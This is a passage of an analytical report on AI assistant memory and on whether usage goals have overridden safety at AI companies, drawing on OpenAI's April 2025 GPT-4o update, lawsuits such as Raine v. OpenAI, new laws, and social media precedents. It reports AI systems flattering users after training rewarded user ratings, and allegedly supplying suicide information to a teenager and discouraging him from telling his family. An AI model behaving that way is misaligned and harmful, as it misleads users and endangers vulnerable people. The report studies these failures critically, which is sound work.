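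OpenAI replied that a parent and teen need to have linked their accounts for about three hours before alerts can work. Common Sense Media says that some of its accounts had been linked that long and others had not, and stands by its interpretation. It doesn't say how many had, so the dispute is hard to judge. A better test would be to link the accounts, use them only for homework for a few weeks, and then disclose a crisis. If the parent got a prompt alert, the age of the account would be a better explanation than its history of sensitive chats. Even if history does matter, OpenAI's alert system may keep its own records, separate from the memories used for personalization.

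In another conversation, a tester posing as a 13-year-old described hearing voices and going three days without sleep. The tester then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media thinks a request like this should count as a warning sign instead of a routine edit. That would limit users' control over their own data, but safety summaries may help avoid this conflict. OpenAI could delete the personal memory and briefly keep a separate note about the danger, though ChatGPT's reply doesn't show whether it did so.

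OpenAI also kept collecting product feedback during these simulated crises. Late in a conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester which of two responses was better. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. The software that made these requests evidently didn't detect the simulated danger.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions common among young people. They compared the assistants' overall performance and did not focus on memory.

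Outside testers wouldn't need OpenAI's help to compare ChatGPT with and without memory. A user can open a temporary chat that draws on her existing memories or an unpersonalized one that doesn't, and neither adds to those memories. A tester could build up a realistic history on one account, then ask the same question many times in both kinds of chat. She would have to leave custom instructions and plugins empty, because the unpersonalized chat excludes those too. OpenAI's safety notes could still affect both kinds of chat, so the comparison would measure only the effect of ordinary memory, which academic benchmarks have had to imitate.

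Professional evaluators with access inside a company could learn more, such as which notes the software retrieved for a particular answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety organization, contributed evaluations to the Astra card. Both evaluated alignment, and the institute also examined how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. To extend this work to memory, OpenAI would probably have to give them realistic user histories as well as the model.

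### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines them as systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by, among other features, retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

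California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Memory makes it harder for a company to argue that the law doesn't apply to its general assistant. Companies must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also send the state's suicide prevention office a yearly report that includes how many times they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue.

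Neither law requires a company to compare its chatbot with memory on and off. A company could satisfy both with a good system for detecting suicidal messages and still never check whether memory makes its assistant endorse bad investments. The laws may still lead to more testing, because a company that risks a lawsuit over an inadequate protocol has a reason to check whether its protocol works for longtime users. This effect of partial liability, described earlier, applies mainly to suicide and self-harm.

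The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and to document the results. Developers must also assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

The duty applies to the model, though, while memory is part of the product built around it. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. There is a reasonable case for testing that risk with memories in place, since a model can better tailor its arguments to a user if it has notes on what they fear. But the Act itself doesn't require that test. Much of the documentation also goes to regulators rather than the public, so European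 law could lead companies to test memory more without outsiders knowing.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how they make money from user engagement, and how they measure, test for and monitor harm before and after release. Comparing a company's answers could show what it knew about a feature's commercial value when it decided how much to test it.

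The orders are part of a study and don't accuse any company of breaking the law. Companies send their answers to the FTC, which decides what to publish and can take years to do so. It sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. A delay that long would matter for memory, since ChatGPT's memory went from a short list of saved notes to dreaming in little more than two years.

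## Have usage goals overridden safety warnings at AI companies?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in an A/B test, although some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much. The company published two accounts of the episode, so it is probably the best documented case of an AI company weighing usage figures against a warning. Most evidence about other cases comes from lawsuits and leaked documents. Even where a usage goal did affect a decision, memory may have had nothing to do with the harm that followed.

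### How training made GPT-4o more flattering

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small training changes separately, then combine the best into one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

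According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to reward agreement. The update also changed memory and how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

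To see how this can happen, suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. With invented numbers, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9.

| Weight on main signal / user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Which answer training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 | Honest |
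| 62.5% / 37.5% | 6.5 | 6.5 | Neither |
| 50% / 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 | Flattering |

A model can end up flattering people without anyone deciding that it should. The result changes once user ratings count for more than 37.5% of the score. After the real update, ChatGPT told a user who jokingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

### The warning before launch

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks, none of which was designed to measure sycophancy.

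| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Good enough to go on to the A/B test |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
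| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between answers, usage patterns | Users liked it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and excessive agreement | Not yet part of the release process |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because of some experts' subjective doubts. It says it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the ...", and it has since called this the wrong decision.

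In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that OpenAI tested several versions of ChatGPT and that the winner, known internally as HH, made users more likely to come back each day. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

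The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees say a team had identified sycophancy and was discussing it. Most of the employees spoke anonymously, and the Times had sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, but OpenAI's account confirms the outline of the story. OpenAI also admits that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

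The missing test is good evidence that OpenAI under-tested for sycophancy. The company knew about the risk and had instructed the model to avoid sycophancy in its official guidelines, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. In a simple version, testers ask the model the same question with and without the user's opinion and check whether the answer changes, so cost can hardly explain why OpenAI had no such test. That version might have missed the lavish praise in the April update, but OpenAI had nothing in its release process designed to catch either kind of sycophancy, though it was researching related issues such as emotional reliance.

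Usage data clearly helped HH win, but this doesn't show that OpenAI knowingly accepted a less safe model in order to grow. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update, treats retention as a sign that a product is useful. A manager who believes that can read a rise in daily returns as evidence that a model is better. Such a manager doesn't have to choose growth over safety, because the figures seem to support releasing the model on both counts.

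An A/B test is also bad at detecting serious harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A test with 100,000 typical users would include about 70 such people. If a new version made all 70 much worse and everyone else slightly happier, its average rating would still rise.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

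The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

That version, called GG internally, dated from late March and had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Sam Altman had complained of sycophancy in "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI accepted some sycophancy and kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. There is no sign that a usage target was involved in this decision.

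OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give expert testers' opinions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These promises directly address the April mistake. The best evidence that OpenAI is keeping them would be an update it blocked despite strong usage figures, but companies rarely announce products they decide not to release.

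In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when flattery becomes annoying after a week, but it won't help when someone enjoys being flattered for months, because she will report high satisfaction the whole time. OpenAI also promised more personalization so that people could choose how ChatGPT behaves, but the people most at risk from a flattering assistant may choose one.

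### Memory's part in the April update

OpenAI wrote that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but added that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". It gave no figures and did not describe the cases. Many summaries of the episode suggest a broader claim about memory than OpenAI made.

The lack of evidence for a broad effect isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test at the time. But memory was probably not the main cause of the flattery. ChatGPT had begun to draw on subscribers' full chat histories two weeks before the update, and OpenAI dealt with the worst of the flattery by changing the system prompt and the model, while keeping that feature. The update's own changes to memory may have mattered more, since OpenAI lists them among the changes that could have made the model more sycophantic.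 The company could have measured how much memory contributed by running the withdrawn model with and without it, as academic benchmarks have since done with other models.

### A target for daily users

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. On October 14, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which had made it less enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company had now mitigated the serious issues and could safely relax most restrictions. He added that ChatGPT would act like a friend for people who wanted that, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

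That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and looks at whether they return because that shows it is useful. OpenAI has also told users, in its explanation of what it optimizes ChatGPT for, that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". Neither statement contradicts the target, because someone who asks one quick question every morning counts as a daily user but spends very little time in the app.

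But daily use isn't automatically healthy. In a joint project, researchers at OpenAI and MIT analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may chat more. But the finding gives OpenAI a reason to check where any extra use comes from.

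The Code Orange is strong evidence that OpenAI had a usage goal and that the head of ChatGPT saw a conflict between safety and popularity, but weaker evidence that the goal led OpenAI to relax a particular safeguard. OpenAI was also tightening some safeguards that October. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's own tests of an updated GPT-5, the share of answers that met the company's standards rose from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency and from 77% to 91% for suicide. A company concerned only with daily users would have had little reason to discourage emotional dependency. The reporting on the Code Orange doesn't connect it to memory, though OpenAI made personalization a priority in its Code Red two months later.

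### Safeguards in long conversations

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

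According to the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o gave a safe answer 100% of the time when OpenAI tested it with single prompts about instructions for self-harm, but 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. Anyone who saw only the first score would have thought GPT-4o handled these requests safely. The second set of tests may also have used harder requests, so the length of the conversation might not explain the whole difference.

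This gap in testing affected people using the product normally, because many conversations last longer than one message. Nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests that a usage goal caused the gap. A company could start with single prompts simply because they are cheaper to run and easier to score.

The statement isn't an admission about memory either. Long conversations and memory both add text about the user to the model's input, so they may weaken safeguards in similar ways, but a long conversation can weaken them even with memory off. OpenAI discussed dangers that carry over between conversations only as a problem it was still researching. In May 2026, it announced safety summaries, an attempt to solve that problem.

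OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5 is more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. Nina Vasan's Stanford laboratory tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media in October 2025. She praised its advice but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Wong replied that OpenAI had meaningfully improved its safeguards in long conversations.

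### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI published its statement on long conversations the same day that Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger. Their *First Amended Complaint* lists "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" among features that they say OpenAI designed to create psychological dependency. They allege that OpenAI turned memory on by default, that Adam left it on, and that ChatGPT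 stored his values, beliefs and tastes and used them to keep him engaged.

They also make nearly the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT used information about Adam to make conversations feel personal but failed to use it to protect him. By their account, its memory recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", while a separate moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. They say ChatGPT still continued to treat each message as if he meant no harm.

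Both allegations could be true, but they need different tests. OpenAI would have to test whether memory makes vulnerable users more dependent on ChatGPT, and separately whether ChatGPT detects a danger that is obvious from a user's history but hard to see in the latest message. Turning memory off might reduce the first problem but make the second worse.

Age is a simple example of the second problem. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had historically specified one ideal behavior for users of all ages, and that as ChatGPT grew, it had added protections for users it knew were under 18. Storing a user's age can protect a child only if the company has also decided what the assistant should do differently for children.

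The timing limits what this case can show about the other events of that spring. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update played no part in his death. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's use of full chat histories on April 10, the day before he died, so almost all the memory involved must have been the older list of saved notes. He did use ChatGPT during the period of the GG version, which Altman later described as too sycophantic.

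The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to launch a day before Google was due to present a new Gemini model. They quote an employee who said the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". If this is accurate, competition reduced the time available for testing. But the allegation doesn't show how OpenAI tested memory. The complaint describes memory as a feature that arrived with GPT-4o, but OpenAI had begun testing it with users in February 2024.

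OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to a report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

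The figure of 100 referrals is consistent with the Raines' account. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so it could have recommended help many times and still given dangerous answers at other times. Neither number shows whether stored notes affected the dangerous answers, and the court would have to establish that they did before it could blame memory.

### The other lawsuits against OpenAI

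In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project announced seven other suits on behalf of ChatGPT users and their families. They listed persistent memory, sycophancy and human-like displays of empathy among the features they said OpenAI had built to maximize engagement. The lawyers had good reason to attribute the harm to the product's design, because product liability law covers defective designs, while a company might defend its chatbot's words as speech.

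In early February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits in California's state courts and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit. The order puts similar cases before one judge but doesn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective. Later that month, OpenAI told readers in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to expect more suits, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had informed the court they planned to file them.

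In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. He ruled that the state cases would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not find that ChatGPT or its memory caused the deaths.

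OpenAI faced more lawsuits in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, in separate but coordinated cases that share long identical passages. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

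The number of suits shows that OpenAI faces a growing legal risk, but it is a much weaker measure of how often ChatGPT causes harm, since lawyers look for similar cases once the first one attracts attention. The suits could still produce better evidence than anything now public, because plaintiffs can ask a court to make OpenAI hand over internal documents. These may include A/B tests of memory and the company's reasons for running some safety tests and not others.

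### Character.AI and Meta

Megan Garcia brought the first major case about a chatbot and a teenager's death when she sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people and to keep children attached to them. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. No trial took place, so no court decided whether Character.AI had put usage ahead of safety. Her case was mainly about sexual and emotional role-play with a child and offers little evidence about memory.

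The evidence of a usage motive is stronger at Meta. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal document setting rules for Meta's chatbots had allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. People who had worked at Meta told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had criticized managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If their account is right, he wanted weaker restrictions so that people would find the chatbots more interesting. The permissive rules applied whether or not a chatbot remembered the child, so memory wasn't the problem here either.

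### Decisions that cost usage

AI companies have also made decisions that reduced usage or delayed income. In late 2025, Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, the app's main use. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. In January 2026, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Both companies were under heavy pressure from lawsuits, politicians and the press by then, so these decisions show that outside pressure can outweigh usage goals, but they are little evidence of what either company would have done without that pressure.

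OpenAI gave up a customer in an earlier, far less publicized case. In 2020 Replika was using an OpenAI model to run its artificial companions, and some users wrote that they depended on the companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to use such apps. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

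OpenAI could be strict more easily in 2021, when it had no popular consumer product and Replika was one customer among many. In October 2025, Altman promised that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT itself by December. OpenAI then postponed the feature to get better at estimating users' ages. It had also postponed ChatGPT's advanced voice mode by about a month in 2024, partly to improve how the model detected and refused certain content. Delays like these cost some revenue, but much less than canceling the product would.

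Delaying Claude may have been the most expensive decision an AI company has made to put safety ahead of usage. Anthropic had a working version in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. Its leaders have said that it needed more safety testing and that they didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a lead among consumers. Anthropic couldn't have known how large that lead would become, and Claude might not have been as popular, but the company accepted a commercial risk before any lawsuit or scandal forced it to.

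GPT-5 is harder to classify. OpenAI made its default model less validating, which some users disliked, and within about ten weeks Altman promised a version that behaved more like GPT-4o. The company restored GPT-4o for paying users soon after the first complaints, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then the removal would have reduced usage only slightly, though it upset the users most attached to the model.

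None of these companies accepted lower usage by withholding memory. The nearest example is Anthropic, which adjusted Claude's memory after finding problems in its 2025 tests, but it hasn't said whether the change made the feature less popular.

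## What did social media companies do when safety cost them usage?

Social media companies have faced conflicts between safety and usage for longer than AI companies have, and far more of their internal documents are public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages to the Wall Street Journal and to American authorities. Lawyers obtained more for trials in California and New Mexico in 2026. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update. Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, had often studied the harm at issue in detail, and the dispute is mostly about what they did with the results.

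### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that there was also a commercial reason, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

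Facebook measured its success with a point system.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

It then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, and an argument with ten significant comments would earn 300. An insulting comment could earn as many points as a congratulatory one.

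That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to produce more of them. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so he had a reason to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists agreed that the new ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

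The data scientists proposed giving less weight to the comments and shares a post was likely to get through a chain of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She wrote afterward that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

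Facebook defended the 2018 change as an effort to promote conversations between family and friends. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesperson said, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. A later experiment supports both Facebook and its critics. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, removed reshared posts from some consenting users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't change detectably. They also clicked and reacted less, so removing reshares did reduce usage.

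In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook had accepted less time spent in order to protect comments and daily users. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimize for time spent is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat a safety measure that reduced daily users.

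Facebook made a similar choice in 2020, according to a New York Times report that November. It had surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. Using the model reduced how often people saw those posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company approved a weaker version that didn't reduce the number of visits.

### Instagram and teenagers

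In a 2019 slide that Haugen disclosed, Instagram researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the research covered 12 problems, and that on all of them except body image, teenage girls who were struggling said Instagram helped more often than they said it made things worse. These answers are the girls' own opinions of what affected them, which can be wrong in either direction, but they gave Instagram a good reason to investigate further.

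Other documents concern how much teenagers used the app. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a 2018 internal report that described features such as autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". A 2022 presentation estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. In 2023, Meta's researchers wrote that "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", which are predictions of what a teenager would respond to.

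Safety and usage conflicted most clearly over private accounts, which strangers can't see without the user's approval. In June 2019, Meta found in its own tests that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults seeking to exploit children, were teenagers. That year its researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default, according to a brief that school districts and other plaintiffs filed in federal court. The plaintiffs allege that Instagram's growth team estimated the change would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year, and that Meta held off on the change for that reason. Meta says the plaintiffs rely on cherry-picked quotes.

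Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16 in July 2021. It began putting all users under 18 into private "Teen Accounts" in September 2024, about five years after the alleged recommendation. By then Meta faced lawsuits from dozens of states. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the New Mexico case, found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the litigation. The timing suggests that legal pressure changed Meta's decision, though the company may also have found ways to lose less usage.

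### The 2026 trials

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a woman, now 20, who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the $6 million award was punitive and that Meta was responsible for 70% of the total.

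The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that YouTube appealed less than a week later. The second Los Angeles trial never reached a verdict because the plaintiffs settled with all four companies by early November. Snap settled last, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

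In August, Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people's mental health problems. Meta said it would appeal. The same month, it agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). In October, another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech.

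New Mexico's total of $942 million is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The states' settlement is much larger, at up to three and a half months of profit, but it came about seven years after the internal warnings of 2019. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat $18 billion due in seven years as about $9 billion today, then multiply that by its estimated chance of having to pay. Even a large eventual liability can therefore have had little influence on the original decision.

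These cases are better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm it caused. Biedscheid accepted an expert's estimate that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. The estimate came from a survey and was adjusted for other causes the survey measured. Meta's experts argued that the research doesn't establish that social media causes such problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive, but he accepted that other companies shared responsibility and that Meta's platforms were valuable to many people.

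The judge agreed that endless scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms contribute to compulsive use, but he didn't order Meta to change them. Such an order might violate free speech law or Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He also thought that restricting these features only at Meta could damage the company, since its competitors used them too. He did ban most notifications to teenagers overnight and during school, and limited teenagers to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. His concern about competition supports the companies' best excuse, that a safety measure can hurt a company much more when no other company adopts it.

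### YouTube changes its target twice

YouTube used to recommend videos largely by how many clicks they got, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it began to favor videos that people watched for longer. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the loss because it thought watch time was a better measure of what viewers valued. It set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

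But people can also spend hours watching conspiracy theories. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that YouTube employees had warned for years about false and extreme videos and proposed ways to stop recommending them, while executives concentrated on engagement. YouTube told Bloomberg that tackling these problems had been its main focus for the previous two years.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer harmful falsehoods such as fake miracle cures. It left the videos on the site. YouTube said that by December Americans were spending 70% less time watching this material through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid tracked recommendations from more than a thousand channels and found a smaller improvement, with YouTube recommending conspiracy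 videos about 40% less often by early 2020 than when it announced the change.

YouTube gave up some engagement, but probably not much. Even if recommended borderline videos had made up 1% of all viewing, cutting them by 70% would have reduced total viewing by only 0.7%, and by less if people watched something else instead. Goodrow also reported that showing fewer tabloid-style videos had increased total watch time by half a percent over two and a half months. YouTube was under pressure from politicians and the press, and major advertisers had withdrawn in 2017 after their ads appeared beside extremist videos. Its decision shows that a company under such pressure will accept a small loss of usage, but it doesn't show what the company would do if the loss were large.

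### When short tests give the wrong answer

Companies may overestimate how much a safety measure will reduce usage if they test it for only a few weeks. Meta's May 2020 presentation about teenagers included a diagram in which "Fewer Notifications" led to "Fewer Sessions", which led to "Less Time Spent". A short test would usually show this, because notifications remind people to open the app.

Facebook later ran a longer test, which its analytics team described in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022). It sent some users only the notifications that seemed most useful to them. These users used Facebook less at first, but the loss shrank over the following months, and after about a year they were using it more than people who had received the usual number of notifications. This is probably because people pay more attention to notifications, and are less inclined to switch them off, when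 most are worth reading.

Google found a similar pattern in advertising. Three of its researchers reported in 2015 that showing fewer search ads reduced revenue at first, but that people gradually became more willing to click on the ads that remained. Google halved the number of ads on mobile searches as a result.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico, said that "very short-term experiments" were common practice at Meta. If AI companies test memory this way, they could reject a safer version that would have kept just as many users in the long run. Suppose ChatGPT stopped bringing up a user's old worries unless she mentioned them first. She might chat less in the first week but be more likely to subscribe a year later.

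However, a longer test won't always favor safety, since flattery may keep people coming back for years. The notification test removes one reason companies test too little, which is that they overestimate how much usage they would lose, but it doesn't replace measuring harm directly.

### How well the comparison fits AI memory

AI assistant memory resembles a personalized feed. Both use a record of someone's past behavior to decide what to show them next, companies can judge both by usage, and both can cause harm that appears long after an A/B test ends.

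Stepanov's account of Zuckerberg's condition is a better guide to ChatGPT's paid plans than the history of features that prolong each visit, such as endless scroll. OpenAI earns nothing extra when subscribers chat for longer, but a company could apply the same condition to retention. ChatGPT's free plan, which carries ads, most closely resembles Facebook.

Someone who leaves Facebook for a better competitor still loses touch with people who stay. An AI assistant is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different one, so dissatisfied users can leave more easily. That should make AI companies quicker to fix faults that annoy people. Memory partly restores the obstacle to leaving, because users who switch lose what their assistant remembers about them.

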